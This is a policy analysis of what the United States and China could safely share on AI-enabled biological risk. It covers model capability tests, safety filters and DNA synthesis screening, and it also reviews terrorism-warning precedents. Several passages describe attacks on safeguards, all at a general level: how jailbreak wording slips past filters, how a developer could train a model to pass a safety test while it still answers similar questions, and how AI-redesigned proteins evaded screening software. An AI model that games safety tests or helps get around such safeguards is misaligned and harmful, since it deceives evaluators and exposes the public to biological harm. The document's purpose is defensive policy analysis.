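A test of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon has to ask about problems involved in making one, because questions from a school textbook can't reveal this. The test questions therefore show readers which problems experts consider difficult and important, and the answers may help solve them.

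The scores can be useful to an attacker too. Suppose a group has adapted an open-weight model in ten ways but has no expert who can tell which version gives the best advice. With a scored test, the group could rank the ten versions, keep the best and repeat. A responsible developer would use the same test to check whether removing dangerous training data had worked.

Even a government that fully trusted China would have reason to keep its test questions private. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model may do well only because it has memorised the answers. A developer could also train its model to refuse those particular questions, so the model would pass a safety test but might still answer similar questions from a terrorist.

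Testers can publish much about a test without releasing its questions. In 2025, researchers at the American non-profit SecureBio and other institutions described the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. They published the scores and explained how they built the test, but kept the full set of questions private. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. These scores are enough to worry Chinese officials, though Chinese developers could learn little from them about what to fix.

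A model may score low only because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. Elicitation methods help testers do this, but a rival could also use them to improve its own models. It is safer to report how many hours the testers spent, how many attempts they allowed per question, and whether they gave the model extra tools or retrained it. A foreign reader could then judge how reassuring a low score is without learning the methods.

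The model's owner could also run the test itself. An American institute could describe what a good test should cover, and a Chinese developer could write its own questions with Chinese biologists. No dangerous information would cross the border, but the developer would be grading its own model and would have a commercial reason to be lenient. Alternatively, a third party that both governments trust could hold the questions and report only the scores, though it would be an obvious target for spies. DNA-screening specialists already use another option, managed access, for some sensitive data. Only vetted recipients see the material, and they must accept conditions on its use.

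American testers don't need these arrangements for open-weight Chinese models. They can download the models and test them on their own computers, where the questions and answers stay. But to test a closed American model, Chinese testers have to send their questions to the company's servers, where the company may be able to read them. China therefore has more to gain from a method that hides the questions from the model's owner.

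Bucknall and colleagues point to early prototypes of test environments that keep the test data private. In the ideal version, the developer loads its model into a sealed computer, the tester loads the questions, and only the score comes out. But both sides would have to trust the computer, and Chinese testers may distrust one built around American chips. Both sides would also have to trust the automatic marking, because nobody could read the answers to check it.

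### Filters and removed training data

Many filters use a smaller model that reads questions and answers and blocks those it rates too dangerous. Someone who knows how the filter rates them can look for wording that it misses. Records of the filter's past failures are even more useful, because they contain wording that worked. A terrorist could use them to get dangerous answers, and a competitor could use them to copy restricted abilities. Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios accuses the Chinese campaigns of using jailbreaks to expose proprietary information.

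There is still a case for sharing failures. If an American company fixes its filter and tells nobody, Chinese models may remain vulnerable to the same trick. The company could wait until the fix works, then describe the type of weakness.

Delaying disclosure won't help with weaknesses that nobody can repair, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. In those cases, a company could report only how serious the weakness is. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden help, from narrow ones that work only in particular circumstances. If a company announced that its testers had needed 300 hours to find a universal jailbreak, a Chinese developer would learn roughly how much testing to pay for, but not how to perform the jailbreak.

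The general design of a safeguard is often less sensitive. Ghaffary and Eastland describe how Fable 5 passes some questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. A Chinese company could copy this design, and a terrorist who knew about it would still get the weaker model's answers.

Lists of removed training data are harder to share. A developer that leaves dangerous papers out of its training data may end up with a list of them, which an attacker could use as a reading guide even if every paper is public. Sharing a program that finds such papers is no safer, because an attacker could run it on a large library to produce a similar list. Developers can instead share which broad categories they removed, how much data they removed, and whether the model became worse at ordinary biology. A Chinese developer could then ask Chinese biologists to draw up its own list.

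The two sides might want to know how much their lists overlap, since each may have missed papers in the other's language. They could find out through encrypted comparison:

1. Each side scrambles its entries with a secret key and sends them to the other.
2. The other side scrambles them again with its own key, shuffles them and sends them back.
3. The order of the two keys makes no difference, so a paper on both lists ends up as the same code. The two sides count the matching codes without being able to read the rest.

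A partner could still cheat by submitting a list with only one paper. The total would then show whether that paper was on the American list, and the partner could repeat this with other papers. The two sides would therefore have to set a minimum list length and limit the number of comparisons.

### Suspects and threat assessments

Encrypted comparison would work less well for the names of suspects. The simplest version finds only exact matches, and a Chinese name can be spelled several ways in Latin letters. Even sharing only the number of matches could reveal too much, because a government could fill its list with the names of its own spies to learn whether the other had noticed any of them.

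A government that openly shares suspects' names may expose an informant, alert a suspect, or harm an innocent person. American officials would worry that Beijing might detain someone on weak evidence or treat a political opponent as a terrorist, and Chinese officials would have doubts about American lists.

Intelligence services often share a warning without revealing its source, by preparing a version of the report that contains only what the recipient needs to act. An American service might tell China that somebody in a certain city is trying to obtain a certain class of material, without saying whether the information came from an informant or an intercepted message. Chinese officials could then alert suppliers and laboratories. They would have trouble judging how reliable the warning was, though the sender can help by stating how confident it is. A very specific warning may still reveal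 the source if only a few people knew about the plan.

Classified threat assessments lose more of their value when a government reduces them to a form that is safer to share. They combine what the government knows about hostile groups with its view of which attacks are feasible and where its defences would fail, and a rival would learn from all of it. It is safer to share a general judgement, such as that trained insiders now worry the government more than novices do. This could help the other country decide where to spend money, but it wouldn't help either country close a particular gap in its defences.

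### Human genetic data

Most biosecurity work doesn't need human genetic data. Officials who track an outbreak mainly need the pathogen's genome, and companies that test chatbots need neither. Human data matters for narrower questions, such as why some patients become much sicker than others. People can't change their DNA after a leak, and the leak also exposes information about their relatives, who share much of it. Governments also fear that a rival could use large collections of genetic data to conduct surveillance, to blackmail people or, more speculatively, to design weapons against particular populations.

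Both countries restrict transfers by law. The US Justice Department's data security rule, in force since April 2025, prohibits many transactions that would give Chinese organisations access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans, with exceptions for some federally funded research. The rule applies even if the sender has encrypted the data or removed people's names, so encrypted comparison wouldn't be exempt.

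China's 2019 regulations on human genetic resources bar foreign organisations from collecting human genetic material in China and require Chinese institutions to notify the authorities before giving human genetic data to foreigners. Rules that took effect in 2023 add a security review for some transfers, including those of genome sequences from more than 500 people.

These laws allow some exchange of pathogen genomes. The American rule doesn't count pathogen data as human data, even when it comes from a human dataset. China's genetic-resources rules should pose fewer problems for sending a virus's sequence than for sending a patient's blood, which contains human cells. Other Chinese rules on pathogen data may still apply.

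If scientists need human data, each country could run the same analysis on its own records and exchange only summary figures, such as the share of patients with a certain gene variant who became seriously ill. Lawyers would have to confirm that both countries' rules allow this. The scientists would also have to leave out very small groups, because a figure that covers only three patients might identify them.

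### Telling a rival that its model failed a safety test

Suppose American government testers download a new Chinese open-weight model and find that it gives detailed help with requests about biological weapons. They could tell the Chinese side at four levels of detail, each including everything in the level before it:

| Level | What the message adds | What the developer can do with it | Main risk |
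|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | The model's name and version, and the fact that it failed | Start its own investigation | A leak would draw attention to the model |
| Verdict with context | The score, the pass mark, the broad area of failure, and whether the testers altered the model | Judge how urgent the problem is | It hints at what worries the testers |
| Outline of the method | The design of the test, and harmless questions that expose the same weakness | Reproduce the problem and check a repair | It could help somebody build a similar test |
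| Full record | Every question, answer and elicitation method | Repeat the exact test | It could teach attackers, spoil the test and reveal American methods |

The bare verdict is the safest form to share, but a developer can easily dismiss it. The developer can't tell from it whether the model answered freely or only after the testers removed its safeguards. Anthropic received little more than this in June. Although it had direct access to American officials, it had to work out which report had prompted the order, and it disputed that the finding justified one. A Chinese company that the American government had publicly accused of copying would be much more suspicious.

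Warnings could be more credible if developers could check them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a Chinese regulator believes that 20 out of 100 comparable models have a serious weakness. The regulator expects the Americans to report 18 of those, but also to falsely report 24 of the 80 sound models to embarrass a competitor. Only 18 of the 42 warnings, or 43%, would then be true. If each warning came with a check that the developer could run, the Americans would risk being caught in a lie. If they therefore made only four false claims, 18 of 22 warnings, or 82%, would be true.

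The outline of the method therefore seems best for the developer's safety staff, while the verdict with context is probably enough for Chinese officials. If a certain style of request gets the model to answer when it should refuse, the testers can demonstrate this with a subject that the model should refuse but whose answer would be harmless. They should first check that the same style doesn't also work on American models.

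An honest developer can put its own questions to its model, so the full test record would add little. Instead of sharing the record, the testers could offer to test a repaired version and report the new score. They would need to use new questions and limit retests, because a developer that could submit many versions might learn to pass the test without fixing the problem.

The testers could also send a digital fingerprint of the full record. This is a short code calculated from the file, and it would no longer match if anyone altered the file. If the developer later accused the Americans of changing their evidence, a trusted third party could compare the record with the fingerprint.

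The developer's reply would also be informative. Sheehan argues that American officials can't simply believe Chinese assurances about safety, but a detailed conversation often makes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. A developer that asks which version and settings the testers used is probably taking the warning more seriously than one that only restates its commitment to safety.

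The testers should first report the problem privately, because terrorists would learn from a public announcement which model to download. Computer-security researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, on the assumption that users will install the repair. The Chinese developer can fix the version on its own servers and train the next model differently, but anyone who wants the dangerous version can keep it. Companies that use the model also deserve a warning eventually, which could be limited to the fact that its safeguards are weak.

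The two governments may soon have a direct channel for such a message. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they have agreed to set one up for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. A failed test may not count as an incident if nobody has misused the model yet, so they should decide beforehand whether the channel covers it.

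A warning from China about a closed American model could do more good, because the developer can fix the model for every user at once. But Anthropic doesn't offer its service in China, so a Chinese institute that reported a weakness in Claude might be admitting that it had used the model without permission. American companies could encourage such reports by promising not to act against anyone who makes one in good faith.

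## DNA synthesis screening and laboratory safety

Synthesis screening doesn't depend on safeguards inside AI models, so it still helps when someone misuses an open-weight model. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* adds that DNA suppliers bear most of the cost, so neither country has to slow its AI industry. The screening rules are mostly public and easily pass the test for sharing. Sharing lists of dangerous sequences or known weaknesses in the screening software is much riskier.

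### How a supplier checks an order

A supplier usually screens an order in five steps:

1. A customer sends a file containing the sequence, written in the four letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA (nucleotides).
2. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the sequence.
3. Software compares the order with databases of "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
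4. If the software finds a match, a biologist examines it, because many harmless genes resemble dangerous ones.
5. The supplier ships the order, asks for more information, or refuses and reports the order to the authorities.

Human review is the hardest step to standardise. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, US guidance from 2010 relied on the single closest match in a database. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, had a person review the whole list of matches instead. In the guidance, the US government acknowledged criticism of its method but said that clear criteria for when a person should step in would be difficult to write.

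| Step | Usually public | Usually private |
|---|---|---|
| Customer check | What a customer has to prove | Customers' identities, and the signs that expose a false application |
| Comparison | The shortest order to screen, and the definition of a sequence of concern | Some databases, software settings and known weaknesses |
| Human review | When a person must look at an order | Notes on particular orders |
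| Refusal or report | Whom to tell, and how long to keep records | Names of refused customers |

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) published its recommended standards in full. The IGSC is less open. Its members compare orders with the group's own database of regulated pathogens and with international reference databases, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). A well-organised list of this kind could guide an attacker, even though much of the underlying biology is public.

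The names of suppliers with weak screening are also sensitive. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026), a plan from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls for "strategic ambiguity," meaning that published information should leave a criminal unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

### The new American policy

According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), screening in the United States began as a private effort after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. It stayed voluntary for two decades. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a staff paper for a national commission on biotechnology, noted that no law required suppliers to act on suspicious orders.

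In April 2024 the White House told scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened orders. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that a presidential order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace these rules. The replacement came 15 months late, and suppliers were somewhat confused in the meantime. A stricter part of the old framework, due to take effect on 13 October 2026, required suppliers to flag sequences based on their function as well as their similarity to other sequences. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

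The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

- Federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
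- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- A violation can cost a researcher their funding and bar them from more for up to five years. It can also count against the whole institution.

NIST will also test suppliers and attack the screening software to find weaknesses, which is a big change from letting companies vouch for themselves. The IGSC, for example, required companies to demonstrate their screening to join but never required a retest.

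The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier that serves only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports two more criticisms from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University: the rules on machines apply only to new ones, and people can modify DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

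Congress could close the gap for private customers. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers, whoever their customers are. NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market. They have a commercial reason, since they compete with firms that skip the checks.

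### International standards and China's suppliers

The United States and China already have a common technical text in ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024. It is mainly a quality standard for synthetic genes, but it also covers the screening of orders and customers. It is voluntary, though a regulator or a large customer can require it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends that American rules align with ISO standards. That would also suit China, which could adopt the same requirements without appearing to copy an American policy.

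The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, tries to make screening cheaper and more consistent. Its free software, the Common Mechanism, gives suppliers a basic way to compare sequences. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies and experts have worked with IBBIS.

China has no mandatory national system for DNA synthesis screening. According to ChinaTalk, parts of the country's Biosecurity Law could plausibly support one. The National Health Commission revised its rules on human genetic resources in November 2026, but as Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* describes them, they cover human samples and data, so they don't fill this gap.

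Some of China's largest DNA suppliers screen their orders. GenScript helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), and a subsidiary of the genomics company BGI joined in 2017. Smaller companies are a greater concern. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, but it had about 13% of sales in 2023, based on market figures in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang, 2025). These figures come from different counts, but they suggest that many Chinese suppliers are small. Small companies are less able to employ biologists to review screening matches, so free software and training would probably help them more than another statement of principles.

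ChinaTalk also argues that China's extensive identity checks give it an advantage in screening customers. The checks would make it harder to order under a false name, but they don't show why a customer wants a sequence, which a supplier also needs to know.

In *基因合成筛查的机制及应用*, the Chinese specialists Wang Leifan, Sun Tao and Zhang Weiwen (2025) urge China to build an independent screening system soon. They treat screening as national digital infrastructure that bears on export controls and data security. China and the United States could still cooperate, because two national systems can follow the same standard without either country having to send its companies' orders abroad.

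### Why a gap in one country weakens the other

If an American supplier rejects a customer, the customer can try a Chinese one, and vice versa. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 suppliers worldwide catch every dangerous order and the other 20 don't screen at all. A buyer who tries suppliers at random has a 20% chance of getting a dangerous order filled on the first attempt and about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) within five attempts.

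Reporting refused orders makes it much riskier for a buyer to try one supplier after another. The first supplier refuses in four cases out of five, and if it alerts the authorities, they have a lead before the buyer finds a company with weaker screening. But a buyer who already knows which suppliers don't screen will go straight to one, and there will be no refusal to report. A report also does little good if an American supplier sends it to the FBI, nobody tells China, and the buyer tries there next.

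The United States and China could gain from telling each other about DNA orders that suppliers refuse. But most flagged customers will be innocent, and a full report might reveal an unpublished drug design. It would be safer to share only cases that remain suspicious after human review, and to include only the broad class of material ordered and enough detail for suppliers to recognise the customer.

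The United States and China could also each test their own DNA suppliers and tell the other what share passed, without naming those that failed. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests by 2030. The two governments should probably exchange even the overall pass rates privately, because if they published a rate of 95% for one country and 60% for the other, a criminal would know which country's suppliers to try.

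American buying power might spread screening without negotiation. Hopkins argues that foreign suppliers may adopt US requirements to sell to American customers. But Washington is weakening that incentive for Chinese firms. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) reports that the US government is due to publish a list of Chinese "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December, under a law that restricts federal purchasing. A Chinese supplier that expects to lose its American customers has less reason to pay for American certification, so it would need pressure from Beijing to adopt screening.

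### How AI-designed proteins got past screening software

Screening software can fall behind protein design tools. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study in *Science*, Wittmann et al. (2025) tested whether screening software could recognise proteins of concern after AI had redesigned them. They used AI tools to produce versions with altered sequences that might still work like the originals, and the software missed thousands of them.

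According to Horvitz in *The Paraphrase Project*, the researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and repair the screening software. GlobalSpec reports that the repaired software caught 97% of the most dangerous designs in a second trial. The researchers worked only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be harmful, so many of the 3% that the software missed may not work. The study is good evidence that the software had a serious gap, but it can't show how much easier the gap made an attack.

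The companies released their fixes before the paper was published. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reasonably concludes that screening needs regular maintenance and that someone has to pay for it. A Chinese supplier that adopted a good tool in 2024 and never updated it could comply with a rule that only required screening, yet miss sequences that other suppliers now catch.

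### Could Chinese institutions use the withheld data?

The researchers and the journal withheld some of the data and software and asked IBBIS to decide who had a legitimate need for them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who led the project, called this the first use of such managed access for a scientific publication. Microsoft has said IBBIS sorts the material by how dangerous it is, has experts review each request, and requires approved users to sign an agreement.

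IBBIS is better suited than an American agency to decide which Chinese applicants get access. It is based in a neutral country, already has contacts in China, and would have no reason to ask a Chinese supplier for its government's secrets. A Chinese company that screens thousands of orders has as much reason to want better software as an American one.

The obstacles are mostly outside IBBIS's control. It can't easily inspect a laboratory in Tianjin or enforce a contract there, and Chinese law can oblige an organisation to assist the state's intelligence services. Transferring the unpublished data might also require an American export licence. An American company on the project might fear the political reaction if a recipient later appeared on a government blacklist.

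Most Chinese institutions could do without the data, though. A supplier could use the repaired software without seeing the sequences that exposed the flaw. A university that develops its own screening tool could have it tested by IBBIS, which would run it on the withheld designs and return only the percentage caught. NIST has already tested screening tools on sequences whose identities it kept from the developers. IBBIS would have to limit the number of attempts so that nobody could reconstruct the designs from small changes in the score.

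A few specialists who repair such tools would still need the designs themselves. IBBIS could give Chinese specialists access under the same criteria as anyone else, perhaps on a computer in Geneva that blocks file copying. It should publish those criteria and the number of approvals by country, because Chinese scientists otherwise couldn't tell whether a decision was based on safety or politics.

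### Encrypted screening

Suppliers are reluctant to send orders to an outside screening service, because a sequence may reveal a customer's next product. The service, for its part, doesn't want to hand every supplier its list of dangerous sequences. Encryption can protect both. The supplier's computer divides an order into short overlapping fragments and turns each into a number, *x*. It then proceeds as follows:

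1. The supplier picks a random secret number *r* and sends the service *x*ʳ, which hides the fragment.
2. The service raises this to the power of its own secret key, *k*, and returns *x*ʳᵏ.
3. The supplier removes the effect of *r*, which leaves *x*ᵏ.
4. The supplier sends this code to a database that holds *s*ᵏ for every dangerous fragment *s*. If *x* and *s* are the same, the codes match.

Nobody can feasibly work back from the codes to the key or the fragments. The service never reads the order, and the supplier learns only whether something matched. Anyone who stole the database would get only codes, which are useless without the key.

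SecureDNA, a free service from a Swiss foundation, uses a version of this method. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped found it. Andrew Yao, the Chinese computer scientist who took part in the London talks on AI, and scientists at BGI helped write the paper that describes it. Americans and Chinese have therefore already shared the method, apparently without harm, because knowing how the encryption works doesn't reveal the key.

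The method finds only exact matches, so the service has to predict variants of each dangerous fragment and add them to the database. A dishonest user could try to work out what the database contains by submitting many sequences, so the service must verify its users and limit their searches. When an order matches, a person has to look at the actual sequence, so encryption protects only orders that don't match.

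An American and a Chinese institution could run such a service together by splitting the key, which SecureDNA already divides among several computers. If one part were kept in each country and a third in Switzerland, and any two parts were enough to process a request, neither the American nor the Chinese government could decode anything alone or shut the service down. The partners would still have to agree on what goes into the database. Chinese and American experts could each add entries without showing them to the other side, but neither side could then tell whether the other had added a rival company's harmless product to slow that company's orders. Human review would expose this fairly quickly if suppliers compared their false alarms.

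### Codes of conduct and the oversight of dangerous research

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines show that American and Chinese scientists can write rules together. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, completed them in 2021 with scientists from about 20 countries. The guidelines grew out of a proposal China made under the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the ten principles, scientists and institutions should obey the law, consider misuse at each stage of research, train staff, and be careful about what they publish.

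Nobody had to reveal an experiment or a security system to write the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, and the InterAcademy Partnership's endorsement gave them support beyond China and the United States. But they are voluntary and very general. A university can endorse them without changing how it controls access to its freezers, and there is little public evidence on how many laboratories have changed their practices. They would be more useful with examples, such as how a review committee should handle a project that becomes dangerous halfway through.

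Research oversight raises harder questions because reviewers must consider how an experiment could go wrong or help an attacker. China's Biosecurity Law sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval or registration for the riskier work. The U.S. executive order of May 2025 tightened control of dangerous pathogen experiments and required agencies to stop funding them in China. The two countries could safely compare who sits on review committees, when a project needs a second review, and who can halt it.

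Reviewers should be especially careful with records of rejected projects. These records describe why experts considered an experiment dangerous, so a collection of them would give someone planning to cause harm a list of ideas. Reviewers could instead share broad categories of projects, or invent a case that raises the same problem without including a workable experiment.

These standards also need updating for AI. In a *Nature* article that Homeland Security Newswire summarises, Norman and Bailey propose that policies on dual-use research take account of AI while recognising the benefits of genetically modifying viruses. For example, a committee might need to review a computational project before anyone orders DNA. American and Chinese reviewers could usefully agree on when such a review is needed, without exchanging any designs.

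### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. "Mirror life" would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but in 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape immune systems and natural predators, and spread through people, animals and plants.

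NTI and CACDA state that mirror-image organisms should never exist. The agreement has some practical value because laboratories in both countries work on mirror-image molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs. A promise not to build a whole organism requires little sacrifice while nobody can build one, and no government has to give up a weapon or a profitable industry. Agreement would be much harder if one country were close to building one.

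It is still unresolved where research toward mirror-image organisms should stop. A ban on only the finished organism might come too late, while a ban on all mirror-image chemistry would block useful medicines. Experts have to discuss which intermediate steps are dangerous, but a detailed answer would amount to a plan for making the organism. A public rule could name broad classes of work that need approval and leave the technical reasons to a small group of reviewers.

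### What the seven NTI–CACDA priorities would require people to disclose

The seven priorities of the joint statement, which came out of unofficial talks, need much less disclosure than their broad wording might suggest.

| Priority | What somebody would have to disclose | What could stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Make stopping misuse by non-state actors a shared priority | A public commitment | Intelligence on particular groups |
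| Join international assessments of new biological risks | Judgements about broad risks | Attack scenarios and gaps in defences |
| Invest in technical guardrails for AI and biology | Aims and general results | Filter designs, test questions and company software |
| Require screening of DNA orders and customers | Legal duties, and perhaps the share of suppliers that pass tests | Databases, customers' orders and the names of weak suppliers |
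| Have experts write standards for dual-use research together | Review procedures and broad categories | Files on rejected experiments |
| Build frameworks against mirror life | Which classes of work need approval | Technical routes to such an organism |
| Train future biosecurity specialists | Course materials, and participants' names and employers | Hands-on methods for dangerous pathogens |

Mandatory screening offers the most protection relative to the information it would reveal, because each government can publish a law and enforce it on its own companies. It is also the most likely to be accepted. ChinaTalk describes "demonstrated cooperation", which is close to Sheehan's parallel approach, but each side also shows the other evidence of what it has done. Screening suits this well because an American supplier that refuses a terrorist's order protects Americans even if China does nothing.

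Joint risk assessment is the most delicate of the seven. A joint ranking of specific threats could help an attacker, but officials might learn nothing new from general statements. As a middle course, the experts could compare changes in broad capabilities, with each side stating how sure it is and what kind of evidence would change its mind.

Training is easier if the course covers only safety. A Chinese laboratory officer can learn how to keep an inventory or report a missing sample without handling a dangerous pathogen. Some participants might have trouble getting visas, and export rules apply to laboratory tours. An online course would avoid both problems, but officers who had met in person would probably find it easier to call each other when a sample went missing.

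## Precedents: terrorism and drug trafficking

The United States has exchanged warnings about terrorists with Russia, sent one to Iran, and worked with China against terrorism and fentanyl trafficking. In each case, a government helped a rival against non-state actors, which is also the main aim of sharing biosecurity practices. The senders gave up little by issuing these warnings, but distrustful receivers sometimes ignored them. Fentanyl cooperation lasted longer and involved more people, and Beijing suspended it over an unrelated dispute.

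### Warnings about terrorist plots

In March 2011 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, wrote to the FBI's Moscow office about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an ethnic Chechen immigrant in the Boston area. Two years later he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than two hundred. Inspectors general from four parts of the US government then reviewed what American agencies had known (Inspectors General, 2014). According to their review, the FSB accused Tsarnaev and his mother of following radical Islam and said he was preparing to join underground groups in Russia. The FSB included their phone numbers and email addresses, and asked the FBI for information in return.

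The FSB withheld some evidence. Time, citing The New York Times, reports that this included an intercepted telephone call in which Tsarnaev and his mother discussed jihad. The FBI interviewed the family, found no link to terrorism and closed its inquiry in June 2011. It then asked the FSB twice for more because, as one supervisor put it, the original information "wasn't enough". The inspectors found no record of a reply before the bombing.

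The letter also contained two wrong birth dates, and the FBI's translation spelled the surname "Tsarnayev". American officials copied these errors onto the terrorist watchlist, while a separate border record had the correct details. Tsarnaev flew to Russia in January 2012, as the FSB had predicted, but nobody reopened the case. Border officers let him back in that July without extra questions. The inspectors attribute this to procedures and the settings of his record, not to the spelling. The Washington Examiner's *Russia withheld intel before Boston attack* reports that the inspectors thought it impossible to know whether anyone could have prevented the bombing. The withheld call might have kept the inquiry open, but American officials also had enough information to look again when he travelled.

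A warning worked much better in St Petersburg, where the FSB detained seven suspected members of an Islamic State cell in December 2017 after the CIA told Russia about a planned attack. The targets reportedly included the Kazan Cathedral. The Moscow Times' *CIA Helped Russia Foil Terror Plot, Kremlin Thanks Trump* (2017) quotes the Kremlin as saying that the CIA's information was enough to find and detain the suspects. Vladimir Putin thanked Donald Trump by telephone and, according to MPR News' *Kremlin says Putin thanked Trump for CIA tip on bombings* (2017), promised that Russia would pass on information about any threats against the United States. SBS's *Vladimir Putin thanks Donald Trump for tip* reports that two years later Russia credited another American tip with the arrest of two men suspected of planning New Year attacks in the city.

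Relations between the United States and Russia were already poor in 2017, because American intelligence agencies had accused Russia of interfering in the 2016 US presidential election. Both presidents had reason to present the tip as a triumph, and outsiders can't check how close the plotters were to an attack. Still, the case shows that a rival can act on a warning without learning how the sender obtained it.

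A 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) tells American intelligence agencies to warn both Americans and foreigners of threats promptly "while protecting sources and methods". A senior officer first checks whether the information is credible and specific enough for a useful warning. FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) explains that agencies can waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources or operations.

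The United States invoked this duty before two attacks in early 2024. It privately warned Iran that ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, was preparing an attack. On 3 January bombers killed 95 people in the city of Kerman, according to The Independent's *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack*. Israel National News, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that American officials described the warning as specific about the location and early enough to be useful. Iran International reports that it came more than a week ahead. Iran denied receiving any such warning, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, January 26, 2024*. The two countries have no diplomatic relations, and neither has published the message, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

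The second warning went to Russia. On 7 March the US embassy in Moscow told Americans to avoid large gatherings for 48 hours. The CIA had already warned Russian officials privately. That warning named ISIS-K, according to MCAC's *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024), a press article republished by a Maryland state intelligence centre. MCAC's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* adds that the warning identified the Crocus City Hall concert venue as a potential target. Putin publicly dismissed the warnings as "outright blackmail" three days before gunmen attacked the hall and killed more than 140 people.

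Russia's state news agency, TASS, gave a different account, saying that the American information arrived but was "general" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2024). The timing was certainly wrong, since the attack came 15 days after the public alert. Russian guards may have relaxed once the two days had passed. But Putin was also fighting a war in which the United States armed his enemy, and he had told the Russian public that Western warnings were meant to frighten them. Closing a concert hall on the CIA's advice would have embarrassed his officials.

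A warning is easier to trust if the receiver can check it. In St Petersburg, Russian police could find the suspects and investigate them, while in Moscow they had to guard a building against people they hadn't found. An American warning about biology would therefore be more persuasive to Chinese police if it named the supplier that had received a suspicious order and gave the date than if it mentioned only a group in a certain city that wanted a pathogen. The police could visit the supplier without learning the Americans' source.

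These cases can't show how often warnings work, because the public mostly hears about a warning when a leader publicly thanks the other country for it or when people die. Successful warnings that both governments kept quiet may be much more common.

### The dispute over the East Turkestan Islamic Movement

The United States and China cooperated on terrorism beyond individual plots, but they came to disagree about who counted as a terrorist. They began regular talks after the attacks of September 2001, and the FBI opened an office in Beijing in 2002. China wanted support against militants among the Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people from the north-western region of Xinjiang.

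In August 2002 the United States designated the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a small Uyghur militant group with members in Afghanistan, as a terrorist organisation. The United Nations listed it the following month, with American and Chinese support. Washington appears to have relied heavily on Chinese claims. In January 2002, a Chinese government report had blamed "East Turkistan" forces in general for more than 200 attacks and 162 deaths since 1990. The American announcement gave the same totals but attributed them all to ETIM.

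The United States also held 22 Uyghurs at Guantánamo Bay, where it let Chinese officials question them. It later dropped its claim that the men were enemy combatants but refused to send them to China, where they might have faced torture. It took until the end of 2013 to find other countries to take them all.

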